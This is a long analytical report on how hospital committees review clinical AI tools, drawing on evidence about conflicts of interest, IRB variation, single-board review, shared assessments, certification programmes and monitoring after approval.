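| Doctors who requested a drug and doctors who didn't | Took money for symposia or research | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13.2 |
| Doctors who requested a particular company's drug and doctors who didn't | Met that company's representatives | 13.2 | 4.8 to 36.3 |
| Doctors who requested a particular company's drug and doctors who didn't | Took that company's money | 19.2 | 2.3 to 156.9 |
| Requests for drugs from companies with the tie and from other companies | Met the company's representatives | 4.9 | 3.2 to 7.4 |
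| Requests for drugs from companies with the tie and from other companies | Took the company's money | 1.7 | 1.0 to 2.7 |

The odds ratio of 19.2 is the most striking figure but also the least precise, since the data are compatible with anything from about 2 to 157 times the odds. An interval this wide usually means that one of the groups contained only a doctor or two, so a single different answer could have changed the estimate greatly. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the link with money, because the whole interval lies above 1, but the study can't show how strong that link is.

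The link with sales representatives is better supported than the link with money. It also holds up better in the last two rows, where the link with money shrinks to 1.7 and its interval extends to no difference. A committee that asks requesters only about payments may therefore miss the more important tie.

None of these figures shows that contact with a company caused a request. Companies may seek out doctors who already like their drugs, and a specialist who ran a drug's trials will have taken research money from its maker but may also know better than anyone that it works. Chren and Landefeld still found the links after adjusting for other differences between the doctors. The doctors' ties were also to the particular companies whose drugs they requested, so general friendliness with the industry doesn't fully explain the links. But neither finding establishes whether the tie or the preference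 for the drug came first.

The study also covered one hospital more than 30 years ago. It measured requests, but not whether the committee approved them or whether the drugs were worse than the alternatives. A later review, *Physicians and the pharmaceutical industry*, links meetings with drug company representatives to formulary requests and changes in prescribing, though it probably relies partly on this study.

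A hospital could repeat the study for AI fairly cheaply. It would need a list of staff who had requested AI tools, a random sample of colleagues who hadn't, and a short questionnaire about vendors.

### Ethics board members with industry ties

In 2005, Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 893 IRB members at 100 American academic institutions, and two thirds replied. According to *Financial relationships between institutional review board members and industry* (2006), 36% of respondents had at least one tie to industry in the previous year, such as consulting or paid speaking.

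Most of these ties were not relevant to any protocol the member's board reviewed. But 78 members, 15% of those who responded, had seen their board consider at least one study sponsored by a company they had ties to or by one of its competitors. Of these, 58% said they always disclosed the tie to an IRB official, and 23% said they never did. Among the 62 who had a vote, about 65% never voted on such a study, while 19% always did, although federal rules forbid it.

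A study from the same research institute, reported in the Harvard Gazette (2009), found that many academic IRBs did not require members to disclose industry ties.

Campbell's group repeated the survey in 2014 with nearly 500 members. Medical Xpress' *Study of IRB members' industry relationships finds improvement, but some issues persist* (2015) reports that the share of members with a conflict who disclosed it rose from 55% to 80%, and the share who always left the room during the discussion rose from 38% to 68%. Membership of companies' speakers' bureaus, which the researchers considered problematic, fell from 14% to 4%. A quarter of the members with conflicts still voted, and the drop in that share since 2005 could have been due to chance. Nearly a third of all members did not know whether their board had a policy on conflicts.

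These figures come from members' accounts of their own behaviour, so the true figures are probably worse. Members' accounts are weaker evidence about bias. In 2005, 85.5% of members said they had never thought a colleague's ties inappropriately affected their IRB decisions, but people are not good at detecting this in colleagues and may prefer not to look.

In 2014, more research ethics board members reported a bias against industry in how colleagues presented protocols (14%) than a bias in its favour (8%). This may be because members with ties to a competitor have a reason to find fault. The same could happen on an AI committee. Most voting units on Michigan's committee are informatics or technology groups, and a group that has built its own sepsis model has an interest in how the committee judges a vendor's.

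### What drug committees' policies leave out

Rules on conflicts are common, but they often leave the hard part to the person with the conflict. The clearest evidence comes from committees that choose drugs for insurance plans. Like their hospital counterparts, these are called pharmacy and therapeutics committees, but they work for insurers or state governments.

Federal law requires every Medicare drug plan's committee to include at least one doctor and one pharmacist with no ties to the plan or to drug manufacturers. *Gaps in Oversight of Conflicts of Interest in Medicare Prescription Drug Decisions*, a 2013 report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined how the committees handled conflicts. Half of the committees' definitions did not cover conflicts that federal rules prohibit, according to PNHP's *Medicare Part D drug program wide open to conflicts of interest*.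 Nearly two thirds let members decide whether their own financial interests were conflicts, and more than three quarters relied on members to recuse themselves from the discussion and the vote.

More than two thirds also did not treat employment by the organisation that ran the committee as a potential conflict (Carnegie and Sternfield, 2013, *OIG Report Critical of P&T Committee Oversight*). Most members of a hospital AI committee are employed by the hospital that runs it.

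The auditors couldn't tell whether the committees met the legal minimum of two independent members, because the records were too inconsistent to show who the members were. Ann Maxwell, speaking for them in HHS OIG's *Oversight of Medicare Prescription Drug Decisions*, said that they had not looked for actual conflicts and that weak oversight does not necessarily mean money influences decisions. The Medicare agency objected to several of the recommendations. It already reviewed the formularies themselves, and it argued that a plan with a biased list would cost more and lose customers. That argument depends on patients comparing drug lists before they choose a plan. It is even weaker for hospital AI, because patients brought in during an emergency haven't compared hospitals' sepsis alerts beforehand.

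Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, has drug committees in most states. Nicole Nguyen and Lisa Bero sought the committees' conflict policies from 48 Medicaid programmes, by request or online, and obtained only 27. Eighteen of these required disclosure, 14 relied on members to recuse themselves, and four banned certain ties. UCSF School of Pharmacy's *Study finds Medicaid drug selection COI policies vary, may be inadequate* (2013) emphasises this variation. In 2020, about a third of the 261 doctors on these committees received drug company payments, worth $1.1 million in total. Research payments made up 87% of the money but only about a fifth of the payments.

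Grundy and colleagues found similar gaps in ten countries of South and South-East Asia, where they read 45 documents on national medicines committees and interviewed 21 people. Members consistently had to declare their interests, but only six documents defined a conflict of interest. They found no written rule on who should judge the declarations, and no committee that published them. Recusal was the main remedy for a conflict. Some interviewees worried less about drug companies than about officials who moonlighted in private clinics or pharmacies, or had relatives who owned one. A hospital that copies another's disclosure form may therefore ask about the wrong ties.

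### Ethics boards that earn money from reviews

Independent IRBs reviewed nearly half of investigational drug research in 2021, almost double their share in 2012. FDA officials told GAO that pandemic restrictions on universities and hospitals may have inflated the figures for 2020 and 2021, but the rise began earlier. Drug companies were sponsoring more trials and wanted quicker reviews, and federal agencies encouraged studies with many sites to use a single board.

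Two companies, WCG and Advarra, do most of this work. In 2021 they reviewed about 92% of the investigational drug research that went to independent boards, or about 44% of all investigational drug research. Both grew by merging with or buying smaller boards and have backing from private equity firms, which buy companies to sell later at a profit.

Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that an emphasis on profit or speed could make these boards less attentive to harm. Three thought for-profit boards might be more inclined to approve a study quickly to satisfy a client. Others saw benefits, since private equity money has paid for well-trained staff and the companies offer training that other IRBs can use.

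Independent boards are faster. Four of them told GAO that a first review took about a week, compared with three to eight weeks at three boards affiliated with research institutions. Final approval took about three weeks at two independent boards and about 18 weeks at two affiliated ones. These samples are very small, and speed doesn't prove carelessness. Affiliated boards may be slower because they often rely on unpaid volunteers with other jobs, and university boards may spend time improving a study's design as well as checking its risks. There is no good evidence that independent boards are careless, apart from an undercover test in which one of three approved a fictitious device.

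Jonathan Green directs the office that protects research subjects at the National Institutes of Health. Speaking for himself in *Does Current IRB System Ensure Ethical Research?* (2023), he argues that the dispute over ownership is too narrow, because university boards have institutional conflicts as well. The university controls the board's budget, and investigators can complain to its leaders or take their grants elsewhere. Most patients in a trial don't know the board exists. Green and a co-author propose non-profit boards, funded by the government and independent of research institutions.

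His argument applies closely to AI committees. A department head who wants a tool can complain to the chief executive about a slow review, but a patient can't complain about a quick one, so the pressure on committees is mostly to review faster. This doesn't show that they approve bad tools, just as private equity ownership doesn't show that WCG approves bad studies.

Neither the Common Rule nor the FDA's regulations require IRBs to manage organisational conflicts, but 10 of the 11 boards GAO examined had procedures for them. Some independent boards bar their members from owning shares in the company that runs the board and keep its sales staff out of board meetings. Some affiliated boards exclude officials who raise research money for the institution. Some experts told GAO there was no evidence that the practices they recommended led to more ethical decisions.

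### Hospitals with a stake in AI

Hospitals rarely manufacture the drugs on their formularies, but many, including UCSF, help build the AI tools they use. In 2024, Advocate Health began working with Microsoft to pilot and help develop a tool that turns nurses' spoken observations into entries in the Epic record. In 2025, Cleveland Clinic partnered with Bayesian Health for sepsis detection, Ambience Healthcare for note-writing and Akasa for billing, according to Healthcare Brew's *Cleveland Clinic’s AI strategy includes building the tools from the ground up* (2025).

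A partnership between a hospital and an AI developer can make a tool better, since the developers learn early how the wards work. But a hospital that has announced a partnership will find it embarrassing to reject the product, even if it receives no shares or royalties. The AI committee should see the contract, including any discount or payment that depends on adoption, before it reads the accuracy figures.

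Some lawyers encourage hospitals to take a larger stake. Metnick and Rozier-Byrd, in *Hospitals are fueling AI innovation, should they own a piece of it?*, ask how hospitals can share in the value that their data and clinicians add to vendors' products. They recommend AI governance to keep models valid and free from bias, but a committee that governs a product the hospital profits from has the conflict described above. The article's editors disclose that the authors also have a conflict, because several organisations used as examples are clients of theirs or of their law firm.

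Becker's Hospital Review reports that University Hospitals in Cleveland is giving its innovation and commercialisation arm a larger role in setting priorities for the whole system. The arm's staff may well know more about AI companies than anyone else in the hospital, but they shouldn't vote on whether a product the arm has invested in is safe, just as some affiliated IRBs exclude the official in charge of research funding.

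#### Record vendors that sell models

The best-documented payments to hospitals came from Epic, whose sepsis model performed poorly in Michigan. The news outlet STAT found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The payments were part of an "honor roll" programme that began in 2017.

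Epic replied that its sepsis model helped clinicians save lives, citing a 22% fall in sepsis deaths at Prisma Health and a 7% fall at Yale. If those figures compare death rates before and after launch, extra diagnoses of mild sepsis could explain part of the improvement, as in the example in the previous section. The incentives meant that a hospital could gain up to $1 million by approving software that its committee was supposed to judge on its merits, though they don't prove that any hospital would otherwise have rejected the model.

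Epic also has an advantage that drug companies lack, because it controls the record system through which other companies' models must reach doctors. Healthcare Innovation reported that Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, compared Epic to an app store that sells its own apps and argued that its models therefore needed more scrutiny. But they may get less, because hospitals can switch them on so easily.

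#### Payments to doctors

Medical device companies must report many of their payments to doctors and teaching hospitals to a federal database called Open Payments. David-Dan Nguyen and colleagues searched it for payments from makers of AI devices on the FDA's list. They found about $120 million for 2017 to 2023, including $59.1 million for research and $61.1 million in general payments for things like consulting and meals, according to Psychiatric News' *Physician Payments by Companies With AI-Powered Medical Devices Increasing*. Annual general payments doubled from $6.6 million to $13.3 million.

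Only 79 of the 846 devices had any payments linked to them. Some companies probably paid nobody, but Palmer (2025), in *As medical AI use grows, industry payments to providers remain opaque*, explains that many payments fall outside the reporting rules. A company has to report only if Medicare or certain other public programmes pay for its device directly and the device needs FDA approval or notification. Hospitals often buy AI as part of a larger system, so nobody bills separately for it. Tools that never go through the FDA are also exempt.

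Open Payments also leaves out non-physician administrators, who often sit on the hospital committees that choose technology. A committee therefore can't treat a blank result in the database as proof that a member has no ties.

*Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Bergman, Patel and Shah, 2025) traced $59.3 million to 46,315 clinicians over the same years, an average of about $1,280 each. The money went disproportionately to doctors at large, urban teaching hospitals, which are also the hospitals other committees look to for evidence. Shah told Penn LDI, the health economics institute where he is a fellow, that nobody yet knew how these ties affected the use of AI devices. The nearest parallel involves payments by the manufacturer of a small heart pump. *Industry gifts may influence which cardiac device is used* (Medical Xpress, 2024) describes a research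 letter that examined those payments to cardiologists and raised the question of whether such payments affect doctors' choices.

Clinicians who champion an AI tool may have ties to its vendor similar to the drug-company ties of the doctors Chren and Landefeld studied. However, no one has made a comparable measurement of how strongly such ties are associated with requests for AI tools.

### Which remedies work

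Limits on sales visits have the best evidence. Ian Larkin and colleagues studied 19 teaching hospitals in five states that restricted drug company representatives between 2006 and 2011. The restrictions included limits on access, limits on gifts, and penalties for breaking the rules. According to KIOS's *Doctors Prescribe More Generics When Drug Reps Are Kept At Bay*, the study used more than 16 million prescriptions to compare 2,126 doctors at these hospitals with 24,593 similar doctors whose hospitals had no such limits. Carnegie Mellon University explains that the study compared changes in each group's prescribing, so lasting differences between the groups could not explain the result.

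Before the limits, the average promoted drug had 19.3% of its market. Afterwards its share fell by 1.67 percentage points, a relative drop of about 9%. The change was statistically significant at nine of the 19 hospitals, and larger where hospitals enforced the rules. Stanford, an early adopter that had not been enforcing its policy, saw no significant change.

Hospitals chose whether to adopt limits, so other changes they made at the same time could explain part of the fall. The study also measured prescribing, not formulary decisions. But its result fits well with Chren and Landefeld's finding that meeting a company's representative was associated with requesting that company's drug.

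The UCSF drug committee bans requests from company representatives, and an AI committee could easily apply the same ban to vendors. It could also require vendors to demonstrate products only at its invitation. This rule would be hard to apply to the company that supplies the electronic health record, because the IT department has to talk to that company's staff all the time.

Disclosure is the most common remedy, but there is little evidence that it improves decisions by itself. It makes other remedies possible if the disclosures are true. Alabama Public Radio reported that a doctor on New York's Medicaid drug committee resigned after a news investigation because he had not accurately disclosed his ties to drug companies. Only one of the 11 IRBs in GAO's sample said that it checked members' disclosures against Open Payments. An AI committee should ask members about rival projects, meetings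 with vendors and unpaid work on vendors' products, as well as money. Someone other than the member should decide what counts as a conflict.

Recusal stops a member with a conflict from voting, as long as the member leaves the room. In the 2014 IRB survey, about a third of members with conflicts did not always leave. A chair can fix this by reading out the known conflicts before each agenda item and recording who left. Recusal doesn't work for an institutional conflict, because the whole committee would have to leave.

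A stricter approach is to exclude people with financial ties from membership. Grundy and colleagues cite an analysis of FDA advisory panels in which members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote in its favour. This is closer to evidence of bias than anything in the IRB surveys, though the drug's merit might explain both why a specialist took the company's money and why they voted for the drug. The voting data also don't show whether excluding such members leads to better decisions.

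An independent evidence summary limits how much a biased member can affect what everyone else knows. Thailand has tried a similar approach on a large scale. Its main public insurance scheme uses assessments from a research programme that accepts no money from for-profit companies and has procedures for managing conflicts. Its scheme for civil servants relied on expert opinion and had no process for managing advisers' conflicts. Between 2012 and 2015, the civil servants' scheme spent four times as much per member. Grundy and colleagues report that researchers in Thailand attributed the gap partly to how the schemes were run. But civil servants may also differ in age, health and the benefits they receive, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of summaries alone.

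For AI, a summary also allows a data scientist with no part in the project to rerun the local validation and check the vendor's definition of sepsis, so the committee doesn't have to decide how much to trust the champion. This work takes staff time, which small hospitals lack, but less than running a trial.

### Whether exclusion removes expertise

As an FDA official, Scott Gottlieb objected to choosing advisory panel members mainly because they had not worked with industry. Managed Healthcare Executive's *FDA announces advisory committee reform* reported that he called it a step backwards to "exclude people for deep experience rather than embrace them for it". Most IRB members in the 2005 survey likewise thought that colleagues who had worked with industry were useful in reviewing its studies. Grundy and colleagues also warn that small countries may not have enough independent experts to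 fill their committees.

One FDA panel's history suggests that the shortage of experts without conflicts is not always as bad as people fear. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration* covers 34 meetings of the agency's panel on gastrointestinal drugs. Members with conflicts cast about a third of the votes between 1996 and 2005, all under FDA waivers. Over the next 15 years their share was between 6.5% and 10.2%, and the panel kept meeting and found other people to vote. This doesn't show that its advice was as good as before, and gastroenterology has more specialists than hospital AI does.

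In a small hospital, the only person who understands a model may be the one who built it. The committee needs that person's knowledge but not their vote. An IRB member with a conflict may answer the board's questions about a study but can't otherwise take part in reviewing it. Sri Lanka's medicines regulator likewise hears from subject experts who have no vote. An AI committee can ask the builder to present the model, answer questions and leave before the discussion starts. It should treat anyone a vendor pays to promote its model the same way.

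That seems a sufficient answer to Gottlieb's objection when one person has the conflict. It doesn't help when the hospital itself will profit from the tool, because the colleagues who stay in the room work for the same employer. An IRB in that position can send the study to an outside board, but an AI committee can do the same only if another hospital or another qualified body agrees to review the tool.

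## Why committees reach different decisions, and whether to share reviews

A hospital that asks another hospital's committee to review an AI tool may get a different answer than its own committee would have given. If only one of the hospitals has a nurse free to answer sepsis alerts at night, it could sensibly approve an alert that the other refuses. Variation is justified when it comes from differences in patients, staff, money or the available alternatives, but not when it comes from the committees themselves, for instance because one has a member who dislikes the vendor.

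Two committees may reach different decisions because their hospitals differ or because their standards do. One way to tell is to ask whether the committee that approved the alert would also refuse it for a hospital with no night nurse. If it would, the difference lies in the hospitals. If it would still approve the alert, the committees are applying different standards.

Disagreements are harder to classify when two committees agree on every fact but differ on how many false alarms are worth one earlier diagnosis, because there may be no single right answer. Their patients still get different care for a reason unrelated to the patients themselves, so each committee should at least be able to explain its decision.

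### One study, many boards

The best evidence on inconsistency comes from ethics boards, because researchers running a study at many hospitals used to need approval from each hospital's own board. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) covers 43 studies of American boards. In 16 of those studies, the same proposal went to several boards. These studies come close to the swap test, since the proposal stays the same while the board and the hospital change.

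McWilliams, Hoover-Fong and colleagues (2003), in *Problematic variation in local institutional review of a multicenter genetic epidemiology study*, surveyed the 42 centres taking part in a study of the genetics of cystic fibrosis. Thirty-one replied and supplied their consent forms and letters from their ethics boards. The boards' ratings of the study's risk ranged from minimal to high. Seven boards gave it expedited review, the quicker route for minimal-risk research, and 24 sent it to the full board. Two of these boards picked at random would have chosen different levels of review 36% of the time.

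The boards also required between one and four consent forms, and ten did not require children's own agreement to take part. Some of these differences could be justified. For example, a centre that enrolled only adults would have no reason to seek children's agreement. But it is hard to think of a local fact that would make the same genetic study low-risk in one clinic and high-risk in another.

Responses varied even more for a quality improvement study based on a national guideline for high blood pressure. According to Relias Media's *Quality improvement study hampered by IRB concerns*, 14 sites approved the study, one of them through an expedited process, but another board refused it because the risk to patients was "too great to justify their involvement". The investigator, Petersen, saw no good justification for the difference, since the guideline had been around for a long time. This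 is one side's account, but the board that expedited the study and the board that refused it can hardly both have been right about the risk.

Boards can also ask for a lot of work without changing anything important. *The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* describes a study whose nine sites exchanged more than 15,000 pages of material, yet its essential procedures stayed substantially the same. The nine boards would not communicate with each other, and the study's coordinators often weren't allowed to contact the boards' staff directly. No participant had an adverse incident, but this is weak evidence that the reviews were unnecessary, because observational studies rarely harm anyone.

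Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, gathered data from 52 studies and found that boards given identical protocols sometimes asked for different and even competing revisions. Competing revisions are worse than extra ones because an investigator can't satisfy both boards with the same protocol. Silberman and Kahn considered the evidence too limited to measure the total burden of IRB review or to guide reform, except for research at many centres, where they thought review by several local boards was likely to be burdensome.

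Not every comparison finds large differences. In *Review of multicenter studies by multiple institutional review boards*, seven or eight boards reviewed each protocol. The time to approval and the number of changes requested varied with the protocol but not significantly with the board, and most of the changes were stylistic or editorial. But counting changes can hide disagreement, since two boards that each request five changes may want different ones.

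*Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* describes a study at 14 sites whose organisers sent every site the same kit of materials. The boards mostly chose similar levels of review and took an average of 14 days to approve the study, with a standard deviation of about six days. The organisers attribute these results to the kits and the nature of the study. The sites had taken an average of 45 days to submit the study, so the boards were not the main cause of delay.

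Some inconsistency may therefore come from uneven applications, which a standard set of documents can easily fix. Boards would still judge risk differently, and even a single board may not be consistent. Andrew Hedrick, who analyses protocols for the boards at Ohio State University, told Relias Media that one reviewer may accept a consent form and another, a week later, may want more detail. A policy committee at Ohio State discusses widespread inconsistencies and decides how the boards will handle them in future.

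Formulary decisions are harder to compare because hospitals pay different prices and already stock different alternatives. The health systems that declined to routinely offer aducanumab had looked at much the same evidence and differed mainly over exceptions. These decisions became known because the drug was controversial, so they are weak evidence of how often committees disagree over ordinary drugs.

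### What happened when research moved to a single board

The United States responded to inconsistent reviews by having one board review a study for all its sites. The National Institutes of Health began requiring this for domestic multi-site trials on January 25, 2018. The revised Common Rule has a similar requirement for federally supported research at more than one American institution, according to *Single IRB Exception Determinations* from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS has made exceptions, including one during the COVID-19 emergency.

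The FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed extending the single-board requirement to research the agency regulates. According to the July 2026 commentary *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, the requirement still does not cover FDA-regulated industry trials, which the commentary describes as most clinical research. Many drug companies use independent boards anyway.

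Usually, each hospital signs a reliance agreement, under which an outside board does the ethical review and the hospital remains responsible for local matters, such as whether its investigators are qualified. Results so far are mixed on whether obtaining one approval instead of 20 saves time.

*Transitioning to the National Institutes of Health single institutional review board model* reports on a trial of two flu vaccines. The 13 sites that relied on the central board waited an average of 81 days for approval, compared with 121 days at the one site that kept its own review. One site is a poor comparison group, but 81 days was also shorter than the published average of 103 days for academic medical centres. Central review cost more than the estimates for local review, and just under half of the people involved were satisfied with it.

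A second evaluation, *The efficiency of single institutional review board review*, followed trials at the same six sites in a reproductive medicine research network. It found that the average time for a board's review and initial approval fell from 66.7 to 24 days, but total time increased, so the other steps must have taken more than six weeks longer.

Some hospitals also keep doing review work that they have handed to another board. *ACTIV trials* reports that sites in the large American trials of COVID-19 treatments had to use a single board, but many still had extra local requirements, sometimes including a review by their own IRB. Some hospitals had no reliance agreement, and their boards needed to learn what giving up a review involved.

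*Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*, a 2023 workshop report, concluded that many of the expected benefits had not materialized. Many investigators and research offices felt that the single-IRB rule had shifted or even increased their burden, and institutions lacked the systems to test whether studies routinely started sooner.

In *Perspectives of Researchers and Research Team Members Regarding Their Experience with sIRBs*, more than 84% of respondents agreed that multi-site trials benefit from a single review board. But only 53% of those who had used one for more than ten studies, and 41% of those who had used one less often, found it more cost-effective than separate reviews. The gap may exist because people get better at working with a single board with practice, or because those who dislike it avoid using one again.

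Most of these studies measure time, cost and opinion. Using a single board removes disagreement between boards, but its decision can still be wrong. Researchers have not yet established how well IRBs of any kind protect participants.

#### What a distant board may miss

In *Local Knowledge and Single IRBs for Multisite Studies*, Klitzman, Pivovarova and colleagues report continuing concern that important input from study sites may be lost. A local board may know that an investigator is already running too many trials, that many patients at the clinic speak Vietnamese, or that an earlier study left the neighbourhood distrustful. A central board can use a form to ask each site about these things, but only if the form's author thinks to include the questions.

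Central review also makes it more important to check the reviewer. The GAO report led the FDA to examine its own inspections, and the agency found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it had chosen to inspect. It now plans to inspect these boards at least once every five years. If hospitals rely on a few organisations to review AI, someone will need to inspect those organisations too.

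### Learning from past decisions

Committees could also become more consistent by looking up their past decisions. Courts publish their reasons and are expected to follow earlier rulings, whereas ethics boards mostly rely on members' memories. A board often learns that it has contradicted itself only when an annoyed investigator points it out.

A consortium based at the University of Pennsylvania tried to give boards something like case law. It tested several ways of summarising past decisions on comparative effectiveness research, which compares existing treatments. The summaries had to be quick to produce, accurate, searchable and complete. Relias Media reported that no method met all four criteria. The group concluded that boards would have to write the summaries while reviewing each study, and planned to test that next.

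AI committees have an advantage because most are new and have few old files to work through. They can write a short record of each decision from the start, giving the tool's version, the threshold, the evidence, any conditions and the reason. The reason matters most because another hospital can check whether it applies there. A record that says "approved because the rapid response nurse covers nights; we would have refused without one" is therefore much more useful than one that says only "approved". UC Davis Health already gives requesters a document explaining its concerns when it turns a tool down, which could be the start of such a record.

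Committees can also make mistakes by following their old decisions. Hedrick gives the example of an online survey that collects only age, gender, ethnicity and number of children. A board may reasonably call it anonymous, but adding a postcode could make many respondents identifiable. If the board applied its earlier decision to a similar survey that included postcodes, it would be consistent with precedent but wrong. Committees should therefore record the facts each decision depended on, and be free to depart from precedent if they explain why.

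### What hospitals can share about an AI tool

Sharing reviews is attractive for AI because many hospitals buy the same product. If every hospital with Epic's second sepsis model had its own committee, Epic could receive the same question about training data hundreds of times. But the same alert threshold would produce very different results at different hospitals, as the gap between Michigan's and Emory's scores showed.

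The work divides roughly like this:

| Part of the review | What hospitals can share | What each hospital has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's documents | One set of answers on training data, definitions, security and updates | Whether its own version and contract match those answers |
| Accuracy | Independent tests, with results for each hospital that took part | How the tool performs on its own patients at its own threshold |
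| Data feeds | A list of faults that other hospitals have found | Whether its results reach the tool on time and in the right units |
| Quality of drafted notes | A set of test consultations and clinicians' scores for the drafts | Whether the drafts suit its specialties, languages and note formats |
| Workflow | Accounts of what other hospitals tried | Who will respond on each shift, and what they will stop doing to make time |

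Sharing the vendor's documents is the easiest place to start, and it has become more useful now that ONC is ending its disclosure requirement for predictive tools. Ignoring a questionnaire from 50 customers is riskier for a vendor than ignoring one from a single small hospital. Vendors may object that some answers are confidential, so hospitals should ask for permission to share them before signing the contract.

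Sharing reviews could save hospitals a lot of time. Suppose 30 hospitals each spend 200 hours reviewing a note-writing tool, 140 on documents and technical tests and 60 on local checks. Together they spend 6,000 hours. If one team reviewed the documents and ran the technical tests for everyone, the total would fall to 1,940 hours, an average saving of about 135 hours per hospital.

Experience with single IRBs suggests how hospitals could lose those 135 hours. Lawyers may spend them negotiating an agreement, staff may spend them filling in forms about local conditions, or the hospital may repeat the technical tests because it doesn't trust the shared ones. Hospitals should agree on a standard contract and a division of work before the first shared review, and count the hours spent on the whole process, not just the reviewer's hours.

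Sharing a review also spreads its mistakes to every hospital that relies on it. Suppose each of the 30 hospitals has a one in ten chance of missing a serious flaw. If they review the tool separately and their mistakes are independent, about three will miss the flaw and adopt the tool, and the rest will find it. If they all rely on one equally careful review, they have a 90% chance of all avoiding the flawed tool and a 10% chance of all adopting it. The average number of hospitals that adopt it is the same, but if the shared review misses the flaw, no hospital will have found it and be able to warn the others.

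In practice, a shared team should be more skilled than most hospitals' own staff and so miss fewer flaws. Also, separate committees that read the same vendor's brochure may all miss the same flaw. Still, the example is a reason to share findings more freely than verdicts. The weakness of Epic's first sepsis model became widely known because one university hospital tested it on its own patients and published the results.

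### Certifying the hospital instead of the tool

The main national effort in the United States focuses on how hospitals manage AI products rather than on the products themselves. It is a partnership formed in June 2025 between the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of nearly 3,000 organisations that include health systems, patient groups and technology companies. In September 2025 they published guidance on the responsible use of AI. Its recommendations include policies, local validation and monitoring. CHAI (2025) describes them as high-level, and each organisation may interpret them to suit its circumstances.

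CHAI followed this in June 2026 with playbooks that gave more practical detail. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists the eight elements they cover: AI policy, organisational structure, resources, management of a tool over its whole life, risk assessment, data, outside suppliers, and staff training and feedback. More than 100 health-care organisations contributed, including academic medical centres and community health centres.

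The Joint Commission launched its voluntary certification a week after the playbooks came out. It covers five areas: governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring and validating tools, and transparency and training. Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) gives examples of what reviewers may look for, such as a written policy on which uses of AI the hospital permits and prohibits, and support for telling patients how the hospital uses AI in their care.

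The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) points out that the programme does not evaluate individual AI products or decide which uses are appropriate. A hospital therefore can't use its certificate to decide whether to buy a particular sepsis alert. Two certified hospitals with similar patients could reach opposite decisions about the alert and both keep their certificates, provided they had followed their own procedures. Certification might reduce unjustified variation by making committees ask similar questions, but it doesn't set a common standard for the answers.

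Research has something similar. The Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs, a non-profit founded in 2001, examines an institution's policies, its IRB and its researchers' practices. This accreditation is also voluntary, and the association doesn't approve individual studies.

The main difference is that an accredited university's IRB must still apply the approval criteria in federal regulations to each study. An AI committee has no comparable legal criteria, so its hospital's certificate depends more on standards the hospital chose for itself.

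Accreditation can still help institutions share reviews. A university that relies on another institution's ethics board instead of its own wants some assurance that the board is competent, and an outside assessment provides it. The AI certificate could do the same for a small hospital that wants to rely on a larger one's committee. That may be the certificate's best use. However, it would be evidence only that the larger hospital has a sound process, and the small hospital would still need to see the test results.

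### The case against shared assurance

Critics of shared assurance reasonably argue that it can create false confidence. A board of directors may see a certificate and assume that an outside body has tested the hospital's AI. Staff may stop looking for faults in a tool that a famous hospital has approved, or a vendor may advertise that its customers are certified. The Joint Commission states clearly that it doesn't certify products, but patients who see the certificate on a wall are unlikely to read the programme's terms.

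A second objection is that CHAI, which writes the standards, has AI vendors as members alongside the hospitals that buy from them. Vendors know how their tools work and can explain which requirements are feasible, but they also benefit from requirements that are easy to meet. Although their membership doesn't show that they weakened the guidance, it is a reason for CHAI to publish who drafted each part and what ties those people had, as a hospital committee should for its own members.

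Voluntary standards can also become hard to refuse. Hospitals don't have to seek Joint Commission accreditation, but many use it to show that they meet Medicare's conditions for payment. If insurers or courts began to treat the AI certificate similarly, a hospital might divert limited staff time from testing tools to preparing documents for the certifier. This has not happened yet, and the programme is too new for anyone to know whether certified hospitals use AI more safely.

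These objections apply more strongly to sharing verdicts than to sharing evidence. A hospital that receives another's test results, with descriptions of the thresholds and patients, can disagree with the conclusion, but if it receives only an approval, it can do little except accept or ignore it.

### Small and rural hospitals

Small hospitals have the most to gain from sharing reviews because they have the least capacity to review tools alone. Hospitals in larger systems can already draw on colleagues at other hospitals in the system, which may be one reason they test more of their predictive models than independent hospitals do. Systems also have more money, so sharing probably explains only part of the gap.

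The Joint Commission's programme is open to critical access hospitals, a federal category for small and mostly rural hospitals. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, has said the guidance should be usable by hospitals "no matter their resource level". The playbooks can save a rural hospital from writing its policies from scratch, but the hospital still needs data and staff, such as a data scientist, for the validation and monitoring the playbooks call for.

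The smaller hospitals in South Africa's Gauteng province checked drug requests against the national essential medicines list. In effect, they relied on a shared review of the evidence and decided only the questions they could answer themselves. The United States has no such list for AI tools, but a rural hospital could do something similar by asking a university hospital or a state hospital association to handle the technical part of the review.

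The rural hospital would then have to adjust the results for its own prevalence. Suppose a sepsis alert has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity at both hospitals. At the university, where 7% of patients develop sepsis, nurses would answer fewer than two false alarms for each true one. At a rural hospital that transfers its sickest patients elsewhere, only 1% of the remaining patients may develop sepsis, and nurses would answer about 12 false alarms for each true one.

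Both committees could be right if the university's approves that alert and the rural hospital's refuses it. The rural hospital can see why using only the university's two figures, its own sepsis rate and a realistic count of the nurses on duty.

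## Monitoring after approval

The rural hospital in the last example expected about 12 false alarms for each true one. That estimate holds only while the hospital's sepsis rate, its data and the software stay as they were when the committee voted. Hospitals and regulators have three ways to find out that something has changed. In passive reporting, the committee waits for someone to notice a problem and report it. In a periodic audit, a reviewer examines how staff have been using the product, usually on a date set in advance. In continuous measurement, the hospital collects data on every or nearly every use, and someone reviews the data often.

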